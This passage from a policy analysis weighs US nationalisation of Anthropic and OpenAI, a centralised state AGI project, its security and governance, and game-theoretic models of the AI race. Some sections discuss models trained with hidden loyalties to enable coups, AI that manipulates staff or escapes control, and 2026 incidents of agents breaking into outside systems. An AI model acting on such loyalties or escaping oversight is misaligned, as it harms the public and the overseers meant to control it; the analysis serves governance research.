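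That monopoly was cheap because Congress created it before a private nuclear industry existed. The 1946 act is therefore a better model for a future technology than for AI, whose companies investors already value in trillions. Anyone who proposes a similar law for AI has to explain what happens to those companies' shareholders.

### The price of OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's shares reached a record $122.18 on 3 December, which made the company worth roughly $1.63tn, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. OpenAI's investors valued it at $1.25tn in November. US GDP is about $32tn a year.

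| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the shares | $82bn | $63bn | $144bn | 0.5% |
| 50% of the shares | $815bn | $625bn | $1.44tn | 4.5% |
| All existing shares | $1.63tn | $1.25tn | $2.88tn | 9% |
| All shares, including those promised to Anthropic's staff | $2.2tn | $1.25tn | $3.45tn | 11% |
| The same, with a 30% premium | $2.9tn | $1.6tn | $4.5tn | 14% |

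The fourth row includes the many shares that Anthropic has promised its employees but not yet issued. With these, the company was worth about $1.5tn at its IPO price of $83 a share, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Scaling that up to $122.18 a share gives $2.2tn. The true figure would be somewhat lower, since employees have to pay for some of the shares. OpenAI's price stays the same because valuations in private funding rounds usually include such shares already.

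The last row assumes a voluntary sale, in which a buyer normally has to offer more than the market price to persuade most shareholders. After a compulsory purchase, a court would probably leave that premium out of the compensation. In either case the government would also get the company's cash, including the more than $100bn Anthropic has just raised.

These prices change too quickly to budget for. Anthropic's shares fell to $73.85 on 25 November, which valued all existing shares at about $985bn. Eight days later they would have cost about $645bn more, or 2% of GDP. OpenAI's price is steadier mainly because its shares don't trade every day. It still fell short of the company's hopes after investors began to worry about AI spending and the possibility that the midterm elections might obstruct new data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding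 at $1.25 trillion value*.

Talk of a takeover would itself move the price. If a company would be worth *V* in private hands, and investors see a chance *q* of a seizure that pays them *C*, they should value it at about

(1 − *q*) × *V* + *q* × *C*.

If Anthropic is worth $1.63tn and there is a 30% chance that the government will seize it, its value depends on how much compensation investors expect. The value doesn't change if they expect to be paid in full, but it falls to $1.39tn if they expect half and to $1.14tn if they expect nothing. A government that threatened seizure in order to buy more cheaply might still have to pay the earlier, higher price for a company it had already damaged. In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), the Supreme Court said that owners should not bear a loss in value caused by a coming seizure once the government has committed itself to it.

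A takeover could damage the company. Foreign customers might leave before American officials took control of their supplier, and employees might leave as their promised shares lost value. Investors also value the company on the expectation that it will sell as much as it can, so a government that nationalised it to hold dangerous models back would be paying for profits it meant to give up. A later section covers how a government could borrow such sums.

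### What the money would not buy

The government could buy all of Anthropic's shares and still lose the people who make its models. Training a frontier model depends on tacit knowledge, skills that people learn by doing and can't fully write down. An experienced engineer can tell when a training run is going wrong, or which promising result from a small experiment will fail in a large one. The government might get the weights and the code by seizing the company's computers, but it would lose much of this judgement if the staff left.

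If the government paid fair compensation for taking over an AI company, the founders could easily leave because they wouldn't need another job. Dario Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10% of Anthropic, a holding worth nearly $150bn at the price of the first share sale, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). If the government paid nothing, they would have less money but would be angrier. On the day of the share sale, Amodei said that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure" when deciding how fast to train and release its systems. People who joined because they trusted that promise may not want to work for officials who had just overridden it.

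Generous salaries would help, although some researchers would still refuse them. Paying 1,000 key researchers $10m a year each would cost the government $10bn a year, about 0.3% of the purchase price of the two companies. The ordinary civil-service scale stops at about $200,000, so Congress would have to create an exception or let a contractor employ the researchers.

Much of Anthropic's computing power would still belong to partners such as Amazon and Google, which supply it under contract. A new owner would have to keep up the payments, renegotiate the contracts or seize the data centres as well. Google competes with Anthropic and might prefer to use the machines itself if its contract gave it a way out. A government that wanted full control of Anthropic's work might also have to nationalise, and pay for, parts of two much larger companies.

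### The case for a takeover, and the case against

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, an August 2026 essay, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the government should wait until the two companies are cheap and then take them over. They think the companies may never make lasting profits, because models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and compete with free Chinese ones, but that the public would still miss them if they collapsed. The government would split them into public laboratories, which would develop models, and regulated utilities, which would run the data centres. Schneier and Sanders point to Switzerland, Spain and Singapore, which already have public AI laboratories.

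Waiting until a company is bankrupt solves much of the legal problem, because the government would owe little in just compensation. It also avoids destroying a working business. However, a reader of the essay replied that if the companies failed, other businesses would buy the pieces. If free models are good enough to ruin OpenAI, the public can use those models too and has less need to own OpenAI. Many of the researchers the plan was meant to rescue would also leave if they were paid like civil servants. A government should also be careful about promising to rescue failing companies, because investors who expect a rescue will lend more to companies that don't deserve it. Schneier and Sanders try to prevent this by ruling out rewards for investors and executives. The companies are still far from failing, since investors have just given Anthropic a record sum.

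In his essay of 2 November, Spencer Ackerman argues that the government should take AI from its owners now, without paying them. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few rich men, says that taking it from them is a matter of sovereignty, and wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to do it. He distrusts Anthropic's claims to be careful, citing a draft bill it supports. As he reads it, the bill would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1bn of damage.

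If private owners really held such a weapon, their moral claim to a market price would look weak, but their legal claim would remain strong, and the Defense Production Act no longer contains the power Ackerman needs. Courts in other countries also protect owners. France had to improve its compensation terms in 1982, after its Constitutional Council rejected the first version of a law nationalising banks and industrial groups. Seizure also poses a political problem for Ackerman, who fears how closely AI companies are working with the security services, because it would put the government that runs those services in charge of the models. The danger he describes would be a better argument for a law against dangerous training, which the government could enforce without owning anything.

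Thierer opposes even small government stakes. He argues that competition shows which ideas work, while officials protect the companies they depend on. His best example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and fares for decades. It grew so protective of the airlines that Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to run it, decided to abolish it. Thierer also fears that a government with shares in AI companies would press them to change their models' output.

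Thierer's concern about speech is serious, because millions of people now ask these models about politics. But the Civil Aeronautics Board regulated airlines without owning any, so its history is evidence against close regulation as much as against ownership. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic also showed that officials can punish a company without holding any of its shares. Thierer recommends broad taxes and general rules, which could share out the profits well but would do less if a company were about to release a model that was too dangerous.

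Reason magazine rejects Sanders's claim that the public deserves half of AI because the models learned from everyone's books, art and code. It argues that "influence does not create ownership," since every invention builds on earlier ones. It adds that nobody knows which companies will matter. Many people once wanted to regulate Facebook as a utility, which might have preserved its dominance. Instead, the share of American teenagers who used it fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022.

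The point about ownership is good, but it raises a further problem for Sanders, because much of the material came from people outside the United States and his fund would pay them nothing. The Facebook example is less convincing. A fund that held shares in every large developer wouldn't need to guess the winner, and a website that loses its teenage users is a poor guide to a technology that may be dangerous whichever company leads. Sanders's case for sharing the profits is better than his case for the votes, since a narrow veto over releases would give the government most of the safety benefit at a small fraction of the price.

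### Polls and forecasts

Americans seem to like the idea of the public owning a share of AI companies. In a June 2026 survey of 1,690 adults by the research firm Verasight, 69% supported "forcing" AI companies to transfer 50% of their stock to a public sovereign wealth fund, as Financial Express words the question. That wording leaves out who would control the shares' voting rights. Support might fall if people heard that the president would nominate the fund's board, or that critics expect investors to take their money abroad.

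A September poll by the Center for Strategic Politics asked Democratic voters about public "ownership and operation", which goes further than holding shares. Far more supported it for AI than opposed it, according to People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026). Its author, who commissioned the poll and favours public ownership, claims a majority only for healthcare, the electrical grid and the railways, so support for nationalising AI was probably below half. Jacobin's *Public Ownership of Key Economic Sectors Is Popular* (2026), whose writer also favours public ownership, describes the AI result as "significant support".

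Neither result shows that people want the government to build AI faster. In an AP-NORC poll that The National reported, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. A government that relied on AI dividends would have a financial reason not to slow it down.

Forecasters have mostly predicted growing state control and said less about who would own the shares. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the US government would have some form of its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028, which could still leave the companies in private hands. Current politics support Cheng and Katzke's view that total nationalisation is a last resort, at least for 2027. A takeover would need a new law, and the Democrats who will control Congress from January would have to agree on it with Trump or find a two-thirds majority to override his veto. Many of them want to investigate the shareholdings he already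 has. A small donated stake is much easier to imagine, because OpenAI has offered one and neither Trump nor Sanders objects to the principle.

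## Putting development into a single state project

A government could leave AI companies in private hands and still move the development of their most advanced models into one organisation that it directs. The companies might keep selling their existing models, while their best researchers and most of their chips went to the state project.

### What a state project would involve

The government would have to merge research teams that now compete and hide their methods from one another. It would also have to pool their computing power, but *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that intelligence specialists thought the links between distant data centres too vulnerable for such work. The government therefore could not securely combine the data centres it took over, and would probably have to build a large new one.

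Staff would need security clearances, and the government would have to guard the sites against spies and saboteurs. It would also have to stop anyone else in the country from training a comparable model. Otherwise a company could continue on its own and hire the researchers who failed the vetting or disliked the rules. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the president might do this without an explicit ban, by using the Defense Production Act to direct so much computing power to the project that nobody else had enough. She accepts that this is legally doubtful without approval from Congress or the courts.

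### The forecast and the recommendation

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that the US government would have an AI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected officials in Washington to become frightened in about 2026 or 2027, and compared this change to the early weeks of the COVID pandemic, when officials went from dismissing the danger to closing the country. A model that helped novices make biological weapons, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside an American developer, might lead the government to start the project. He predicted that a few hundred researchers would then move to a secure site, the leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

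Aschenbrenner thinks that no private company can withstand a determined Chinese effort to steal its models. He also thinks that leaving such a powerful weapon to a chief executive would be reckless, and that competing companies will not slow down when safety requires it. In his view, regulation would be too slow for a year in which the situation changed every week.

He did not insist on nationalisation and suggested that the companies might work for the government as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. That makes the forecast more plausible but harder to test, because a large enough defence contract might count as a project. According to his note for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he had also recently founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he stood to gain if investors came to share his expectations.

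In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes the programme's purpose as "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

Two years later the United States has no such project. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* described Stargate, the data-centre plan that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, as a step towards one. But Stargate relies on private money and has not merged any competing research teams. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared it to the Manhattan Project. The mission brings together the Department of Energy's supercomputers and scientific data for research, and leaves the frontier developers competing with one another.

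The events of 2026 partly fit Aschenbrenner's account. AI agents broke into outside systems, officials had a model held back, and the White House set up a task force. But so far alarm has led mostly to voluntary tests and promises. The forecast runs to the end of 2028, so it could still come true.

### A design for stopping in time

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a US state project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether there should be one. She starts from the possibility that the project could build AI more capable than people before anyone knows how to control it. Her design therefore keeps open the option of giving up the race, and much of it concerns who can stop the work.

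Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, much as Toyota lets workers stop its production lines. One designated colleague would carry out the instruction and would avoid contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever called the halt might have to justify it in writing within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people and finally from the project's board. A saboteur could abuse the power to halt training, but would need senior support to keep the project idle for long. The president could also order a halt.

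To proceed, the engineers would have to convince the board with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the next step is safe enough. They would present one before training a model, after the main stage of training, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it access to more systems. The board could approve each step only by a supermajority. American nuclear regulators similarly ask designers to show that a reactor would suffer a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet calculate such a figure for advanced AI, and Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

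That would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's aim of racing. A president who had asked Congress for huge sums to beat China would not welcome a board that stopped the work because the engineers could not prove it safe.

The board would consist mainly of civilian experts and have legal power over technical safety, but not over how the government used its AI. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the president nominate its members and the Senate confirm them, as with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage, so that the people who wanted to proceed did not also judge the risk. Urgent warnings would travel through a channel like the one American intelligence agencies set up in 1959, which in its first year cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

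The board's independence would depend on how secure its members' jobs were. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Hastings-Woodhouse considers perhaps the closest model for her board's powers.

### How secure the project could be

Jeremie and Edouard Harris spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers and AI researchers. They concluded that Chinese spies had almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer, and that a state project built from the usual parts could be compromised too.

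| Weakness they claim | Remedy they propose | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An attack costing $20,000–30,000 could shut a $2bn data centre for at least six months | Physical protection for a few hundred thousand dollars | Other attacks would remain possible |
| China makes many electrical and cooling parts, and could build in ways to spy through them or disable them | Make the parts at home | Years of delay |
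| One Taiwanese company makes about 70% of the chips that monitor servers | A simple American replacement that is easy to inspect | The government may have to guarantee purchases |
| A researcher can give away a valuable method in a ten-minute conversation | Intense vetting and constant monitoring, including of personal phones | Fewer people able or willing to join |
| Spies can eavesdrop on offices in a crowded city | New sites far from cities | Harder recruitment |

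Outsiders cannot check much of this, because the published version blacks out the details of the attacks and most of the witnesses are anonymous. But the team inspected a working data centre, whose head of security estimated the repair time. Some of the spying is on the public record. A former Google engineer, for example, stole AI trade secrets for Chinese companies.

Staffing may be the hardest problem. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at frontier developers were born abroad, and that many are Chinese citizens. Harris and Harris argue that Beijing puts pressure on people who have relatives or property in China. But if the project excluded everyone from China, it would lose many of the people who make American models good, and some of them might go to work for Chinese developers. Harris and Harris prefer to expand a scheme that lets US national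 laboratories employ foreigners after vetting them.

Isolation and vetting can still fail. The Manhattan Project designed its bombs behind fences in the New Mexico desert, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs, whom British officials had cleared, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

The Harrises think the Department of Energy would be best suited to oversee the project, because it has experience with supercomputers and nuclear security. Most of the specialists they asked, including some inside government, doubted that officials could run the daily work well. The project would therefore depend on the companies' managers as well as their researchers.

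### One project or several

A single project would have fewer networks to defend, and the government could concentrate its best security staff there. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that a very large project might still have more people and buildings to protect than several smaller ones. Such a project might also provoke earlier and more serious attacks.

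Whether one project is safer depends partly on the kind of attack. Suppose three projects each have a 20% chance of losing their model to a thief in a given year, and that these chances are independent. A thief needs to succeed only once, and the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49, or 49%.

A single project would be safer from theft as long as its own chance stayed below 49%. Now suppose that each of the three has a 20% chance of losing its data centre to sabotage. The chance that the country loses all three is

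0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.8%.

To match that, a single project would have to reduce its chance from 20% to 0.8%. Several projects lose much of this advantage if they all buy the same doctored part, because they could then fail together.

One project would end most of the racing between American companies, though teams inside it might still compete for chips and credit. It could set a single standard for when to pause, without the risk that a less careful competitor would overtake it. Having fewer projects also means fewer chances for somebody to build a model that escapes control. Forethought replies that regulators could restrain several companies, and that competition can improve safety when companies examine each other's models or publish safety research to look responsible. The incidents of 2026 suggest that competition alone does not improve safety enough, since some developers took months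 to notice or report what their own agents had done.

A larger lead over China would give the United States more room to slow down for safety. Pooling computing power might lengthen the US lead, which Epoch AI measured at about seven months on average. But if clearances, relocation and bureaucracy delayed the project by six months while China kept its pace, the lead would shrink to one month. Forethought adds that pausing might be politically harder for a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China.

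Several developers can also correct mistakes faster than one. If one relies on a method that fails, another has probably tried something different, and customers can switch. In a single project, everyone may follow one plan until the leader admits the plan is wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse would give each line of safety research its own team, which helps, but the same leaders would still divide the computing power among the teams.

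Forethought's best guess is that a single project would be "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, though the note calls the question very unclear. The guess depends partly on how likely AI is to escape control. The note puts the chance of disaster from that cause below 10%, which is lower than many researchers' estimates. Someone who put it at 50% might accept weaker checks on power in return for a better chance of slowing AI development.

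They also deny that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to build, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. As a compromise, the state could run only the expensive first stage of training and the safety tests, and let several companies adapt and sell its models. Customers could still choose between suppliers, but the project would have each new model before anyone else.

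### Sharing the project with allies

Other countries might restrain a government that wanted to misuse the project. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The members would start with a pilot, invest more as they learned from it, then absorb the remaining projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Access to scarce advanced chips would be a main reason to join. Belfield argues that the partnership would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project led by one state or by large technology companies. But institutions of this kind may take years or decades to build, according to Belfield, and a government that expected superintelligence by 2030 might not wait for one.

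Allies could check the project only if they could veto a training run or keep their own copy of the model. Aschenbrenner cites the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as a precedent. In it, Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against others without each other's consent. Congress, which had not been told of the agreement, cut Britain off from nuclear secrets in 1946. A secret promise between leaders would protect allies no better today. Plans for sharing a project are still rough, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) consists mostly of unfinished work that the group does not plan to continue.

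### Using the project to seize power

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI more capable than people would make it easier for a small group to take over a state, even an established democracy. It points out that until now even dictators have needed soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to run the country, any of whom can refuse.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. Someone who trained the models could give them a secret loyalty, which would go unnoticed as the army and civil service adopted them. A few officials could also keep the best AI for strategy, persuasion, weapons design and cyberattacks to themselves, and use it to gain power until a coup was likely to succeed. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects.

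A state project would bring these people together. It would also remove the rival developers who might detect a hidden loyalty or supply other institutions with similarly powerful AI.

Aschenbrenner thinks private control is more dangerous than state control. He argues that the American armed forces could already seize power, but courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained them, while the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. His argument is much weaker if AI carries out orders rather than only advising human officers, because AI would then have replaced the people who could refuse.

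### Checks on the government itself

Congress could confirm the project's leaders, approve its funding each year and send members with clearances to inspect it. But secrecy could defeat these checks, as it did when officials hid the Manhattan Project from most of Congress and even from the vice president. Members who knew about a problem might be unable to tell voters, and few could judge the technical evidence without help. Harris and Harris want overseers to speak directly to researchers, so that the project's leaders cannot filter what they hear. However, they also want funding that does not expire each year, which would protect the project from budget disputes but weaken Congress's power over it.

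A government could also divide authority over the AI, so that the system would carry out major instructions only if several officials approved, much as two officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile. This would offer little protection if one person could appoint and dismiss all the officials, or if an engineer with access to the weights could train the model to ignore the rule. Emergencies would also create pressure for exceptions. Specialists told Harris and Harris that even the authority to launch nuclear weapons sometimes passes to lower commanders to save time.

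Auditors could keep a permanent record of what officials ask the AI to do and of the rules that engineers train into it. They could then look for orders that serve one person's interests, and test the models for secret loyalties. But a careful plotter could divide an illegal plan into tasks that look harmless, and the tests might miss a well-hidden loyalty. Auditors can also be fired. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who audit federal agencies, in one night.

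Davidson and colleagues also advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single developer could corrupt them all. This would be impossible if a state project barred its rivals. Forethought suggests requiring a leading developer to sell others the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. If this rule applied to a state project, outsiders would have AI strong enough to help check the government's, but each sale would also create another copy that spies could steal.

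## Setting a budget when the prize seems unlimited

Whether a government subsidises AI companies, buys them or starts its own project, its budget should depend on how much the spending would raise its chance of winning, as well as on the size of the prize. Suppose superintelligence were worth $1,000tn to the country that built it first, but progress depended on a few hundred researchers already working as hard as they could. More money would change nothing, so the government should add none. Now suppose being first were worth only $1tn, but spending $10bn on a delayed power station would raise the chance of winning by ten percentage points. The government should pay, because the higher chance would be worth $100bn on average.

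### How the last dollar sets the budget

A dollar of public spending costs the economy more than a dollar, because the government must eventually raise it through taxes, which discourage work and investment. Economists call the full cost the marginal cost of public funds and write it as 1 + λ, where λ (lambda) is the extra harm per dollar. *Circular A-94* (2023), the White House Office of Management and Budget's guidance to agencies on weighing costs against benefits, gives 25 cents per dollar as a reasonable estimate of λ. Published estimates run from 6 to 43 cents.

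As before, *V* is the gain from winning instead of losing, and *p* is the chance of winning after spending *x*. With the harm from taxes included, the expected net gain is

*p* × *V* − (1 + λ) × *x*.

The government should keep spending until the last unit adds as much to the cost as to the expected prize:

*V* × (d*p*/d*x*) = 1 + λ.

Here d*p*/d*x* is the rise in the chance of winning for each extra unit of spending. Suppose *V* is $20tn, an invented figure, and λ is 0.3, slightly above OMB's estimate. Another $1bn of spending then costs the country $1.3bn, so it must raise the chance of winning by at least 0.0065 percentage points, or about one in 15,000. If the prize were fifty times larger, the increase would need to be only about one in 770,000, but the government would still have to show that the spending had produced it.

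The rule works when each extra unit of spending achieves less than the one before. If half a data centre is useless and a whole one is valuable, officials have to compare the complete programme with no programme at all.

### A rival that also spends

The economist Gordon Tullock modelled contests as a kind of raffle, in which each dollar buys a ticket and nobody gets the money back. If the rival spends *y*, the government's chance of winning is its share of all the spending:

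*p* = *x*/(*x* + *y*).

An extra dollar then raises the chance of winning by *y*/(*x* + *y*)², and the rule becomes

*V* × *y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1 + λ.

Two equal rivals will spend the same amount. Putting *y* = *x* reduces the left side to *V*/(4*x*), so

*x* = *V*/[4(1 + λ)].

With a $20tn prize and λ at 0.3, each side spends $20tn/5.2, or about $3.8tn. That is 12% of annual American GDP, and each side still has only an even chance of winning. Including the harm from taxes, each budget costs $5tn, so the two together cost half the value of the prize. If both sides had spent a tenth as much, they would have had the same odds and saved about $3.5tn each.

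However, neither side can safely make that cut alone. The best reply to any rival budget *y* is √[*V* × *y*/(1 + λ)] − *y*, which gives the following figures for the same prize.

| Rival spends | Best reply | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| $0.4tn | $2.1tn | 84% |
| $1tn | $2.9tn | 75% |
| $3.8tn | $3.8tn | 50% |
| $8tn | $3.1tn | 28% |
| $15.4tn or more | Nothing | 0% |

A state whose rival keeps to a small budget is strongly tempted to spend several times as much, so a promise to limit spending needs a way to detect cheating. But always trying to outspend the rival is also a mistake. Once the rival's spending passes $3.8tn, the state's best response is to spend less as the rival spends more, because each extra dollar adds less to its chance of winning.

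### When the biggest spender always wins

In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its bid and the highest bidder is certain to win, whereas in a raffle the smaller spender still has a chance. Economists widely use the all-pay auction to model research races and political contests, according to *The all-pay-auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996).

Neither side can settle on a fixed budget in such an auction. If one planned to spend exactly $5tn, the other would spend slightly more and win. They would keep outbidding each other until winning was no longer worth the price. Then one would do better to drop out, the other could win by spending almost nothing, and the bidding would start again. The only stable solution is for each side to choose its budget at random. Two equal rivals would each pick an amount between zero and *V*/(1 + λ), with every amount equally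 likely.

With the same $20tn prize, each bidder would spend $7.7tn on average, twice as much as in the raffle. The total cost, including the harm from taxes, would average $20tn, the whole value of the prize. If taxes did no harm, total spending would average *V*. The actual total varies, and *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* shows that two bidders together spend more than the prize is worth about half the time.

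The raffle fits the AI race better if luck and new ideas matter a lot, and the auction fits better if slightly more computing power decides the winner. Officials who believe that even the smallest lead decides the race should therefore expect to gain the least from racing an equal rival.

### What the contest models leave out

Both models ignore private money, which matters a lot in AI. In the raffle, private spending reduces the best public budget dollar for dollar. If investors on each side were already spending $2tn, each government's best budget would fall from $3.8tn to $1.8tn. If they were spending $4tn, neither government should add anything.

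Real rivals also differ. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) examines contestants who get different results from the same effort, value the prize differently or bargain with different skill. An American dollar and its Chinese equivalent will not buy the same number of chips or engineers, so equal budgets may not give the two countries equal odds. Rivals can also spend money on sabotaging each other. Hausken (2016) describes models of this, including one in which the ablest competitors are attacked most. A state that pulls ahead may therefore have to spend more on guarding its data centres.

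A data centre built for the race can also serve hospitals and businesses, so some of the money is not lost. This would justify a larger budget than the formulas give, while physical limits on chips and electricity would justify a smaller one. Both models also assume that each side chooses its budget once, whereas real governments revise theirs every year after seeing what the other has done. Most seriously, both models assume that somebody always wins safely, which leaves out the possibility of an accident that ruins both sides.

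### If the prize is infinite

Expected value can't justify spending any amount to improve the odds of winning an infinite prize, because a 10% chance and a 50% chance both have infinite expected value. To choose between their options, officials have to rank them by the chance of a good outcome. Money then no longer counts as a cost, and matters only for how it changes that chance. An enormous finite prize leads to a similar result. With *V* at $1,000tn, Tullock's formula gives each side a budget of $192tn, six times America's annual GDP and more than any government could raise.

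Winning the race is only part of a good outcome. The winner must also keep control of its AI, prevent theft and avoid a war. Write *s* for the chance that things go well if the government's own side wins, and *u* for the chance that they go well if the rival wins. The overall chance of a good outcome is

*q* = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *u*.

Suppose the chance of winning is 50%, *s* is 80% and *u* is 10%. Then *q* is 45%. A crash programme that raised the chance of winning to 60% without lowering *s* would increase *q* to 52%. If rushing also cut *s* to 65%, *q* would fall to 43%, and the government would have made things worse even if the programme had cost nothing.

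A government therefore has to weigh speed against other ways of improving the outcome. Engineers who would otherwise speed up development could test whether a model obeys its developers, or protect it from thieves who would use it less carefully. Diplomats could seek an agreement that gave both sides more time, which might raise both *s* and *u*. A government that thinks the stakes are infinite should put each dollar where it raises *q* most, and should refuse help with anything that lowers *q*, even if the help is free. It should also keep some money in reserve, because if it borrows all it can in the first year, it will have nothing left to spend on responding to what it learns later.

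Supporters of a crash programme object that if the rival keeps going and its victory would be a disaster, a state that refuses to spend still loses. This is a good argument against a budget of zero, and it can even justify a very large budget for speed, because the worse a rival's victory would be, the more risk a state should accept to prevent it. In the example, the crash programme is worthwhile as long as *s* stays above about 68%. If a rival's victory had a 50% chance of turning out well, *s* would have to stay above 75%.

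But those conclusions depend on the estimates of *p*, *s* and *u*. Unlimited spending would be justified only if spending more on speed always raised *q*, regardless of the effect on safety and the rival's response. If the rival hurried too, the odds could return to one half, with both sides taking less care. With *s* at 65% and *u* at 5%, *q* would then be 35%, ten points lower than before the crash programme began.

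### How racing makes accidents more likely

The link between speed and danger goes back to *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams, each with a certain level of skill, competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how many precautions to take, and precautions slow it down. The winner is the team with the highest score, which is its skill minus its precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, explains that the winner's precautions then determine the chance of avoiding disaster.

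The model also includes enmity, *e*, which measures how much a team hates losing. At zero, a rival's safe victory is as good as its own, and at one it is as bad as a disaster. Suppose everyone knows everyone's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ (delta), on a scale where abandoning all precautions gains a team one point. If the leader chooses a level of precautions *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by taking slightly fewer than *s* − Δ. The runner-up would then have a chance of about *s* − Δ of winning safely. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − *e*) × *s*. It will stay behind as long as

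(1 − *e*) × *s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

A leader that is 0.3 points ahead can keep the risk of disaster down to 40% if *e* is 0.5, but only to 70% if *e* is 1.

This result gives some support to spending, because a larger lead lets the leader take more care, as advocates of a fast American programme often promise. But the lead grows only if the rival does not match the spending, and a programme that frightens the rival raises *e*, which cancels some of the benefit. Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. This is a concern because a 2020 survey, cited by Rendall and colleagues, found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed worries about safety.

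The 2013 model also suggested that teams take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* shows that the effect depends on what they learn. Teams may cut corners if they discover that the race is close, but relax if they discover that they are far apart. Spying on a rival's progress may therefore make the race either safer or more dangerous.

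Newer models treat the race as unfolding over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three competing AI companies with the same companies under a common limit on research. It covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering of new models until AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge grows with time, so going slower usually means having better protection when each new ability arrives.

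| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| One company slows, the others respond | Not given | 57% |
| A common limit binds all three | 69 months | 6% |

The companies race because each bears only part of the danger it creates but gains customers by arriving early. If every company raised the share of its computing power that it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, partly because the companies would also speed up their other research. Adding a common limit on speed would lower it to 4%.

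The 75% is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose the strength of competition so that the companies would put half their computing power into research. When he starts from 25% instead of 75%, the common limit lowers the risk to about 4%. The direction of the result is therefore more useful than the numbers. The result also describes companies in one country, which a single law could bind, whereas no such law binds rival states.

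For states, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when it would be in a country's own interest to pause. In their model two states each choose to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause and avoid that risk. The answer depends mainly on *C*, the cost of losing control of AI compared with the benefit of winning safely. If the two states are equal, the winner takes everything and small differences in ability usually decide the race, their formulas give three cases:

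- Below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause.
- Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, the lower boundary would fall to about 0.8. A state may therefore have a selfish reason to pause if it believes catastrophe would be far worse than victory would be good. This weakens, but does not refute, the common objection that China would win if America stopped. A state that is well behind may still race after the leader has paused, because racing gives it a chance to overtake. The model includes no options between racing and a complete pause, and each state chooses only once. It comes from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

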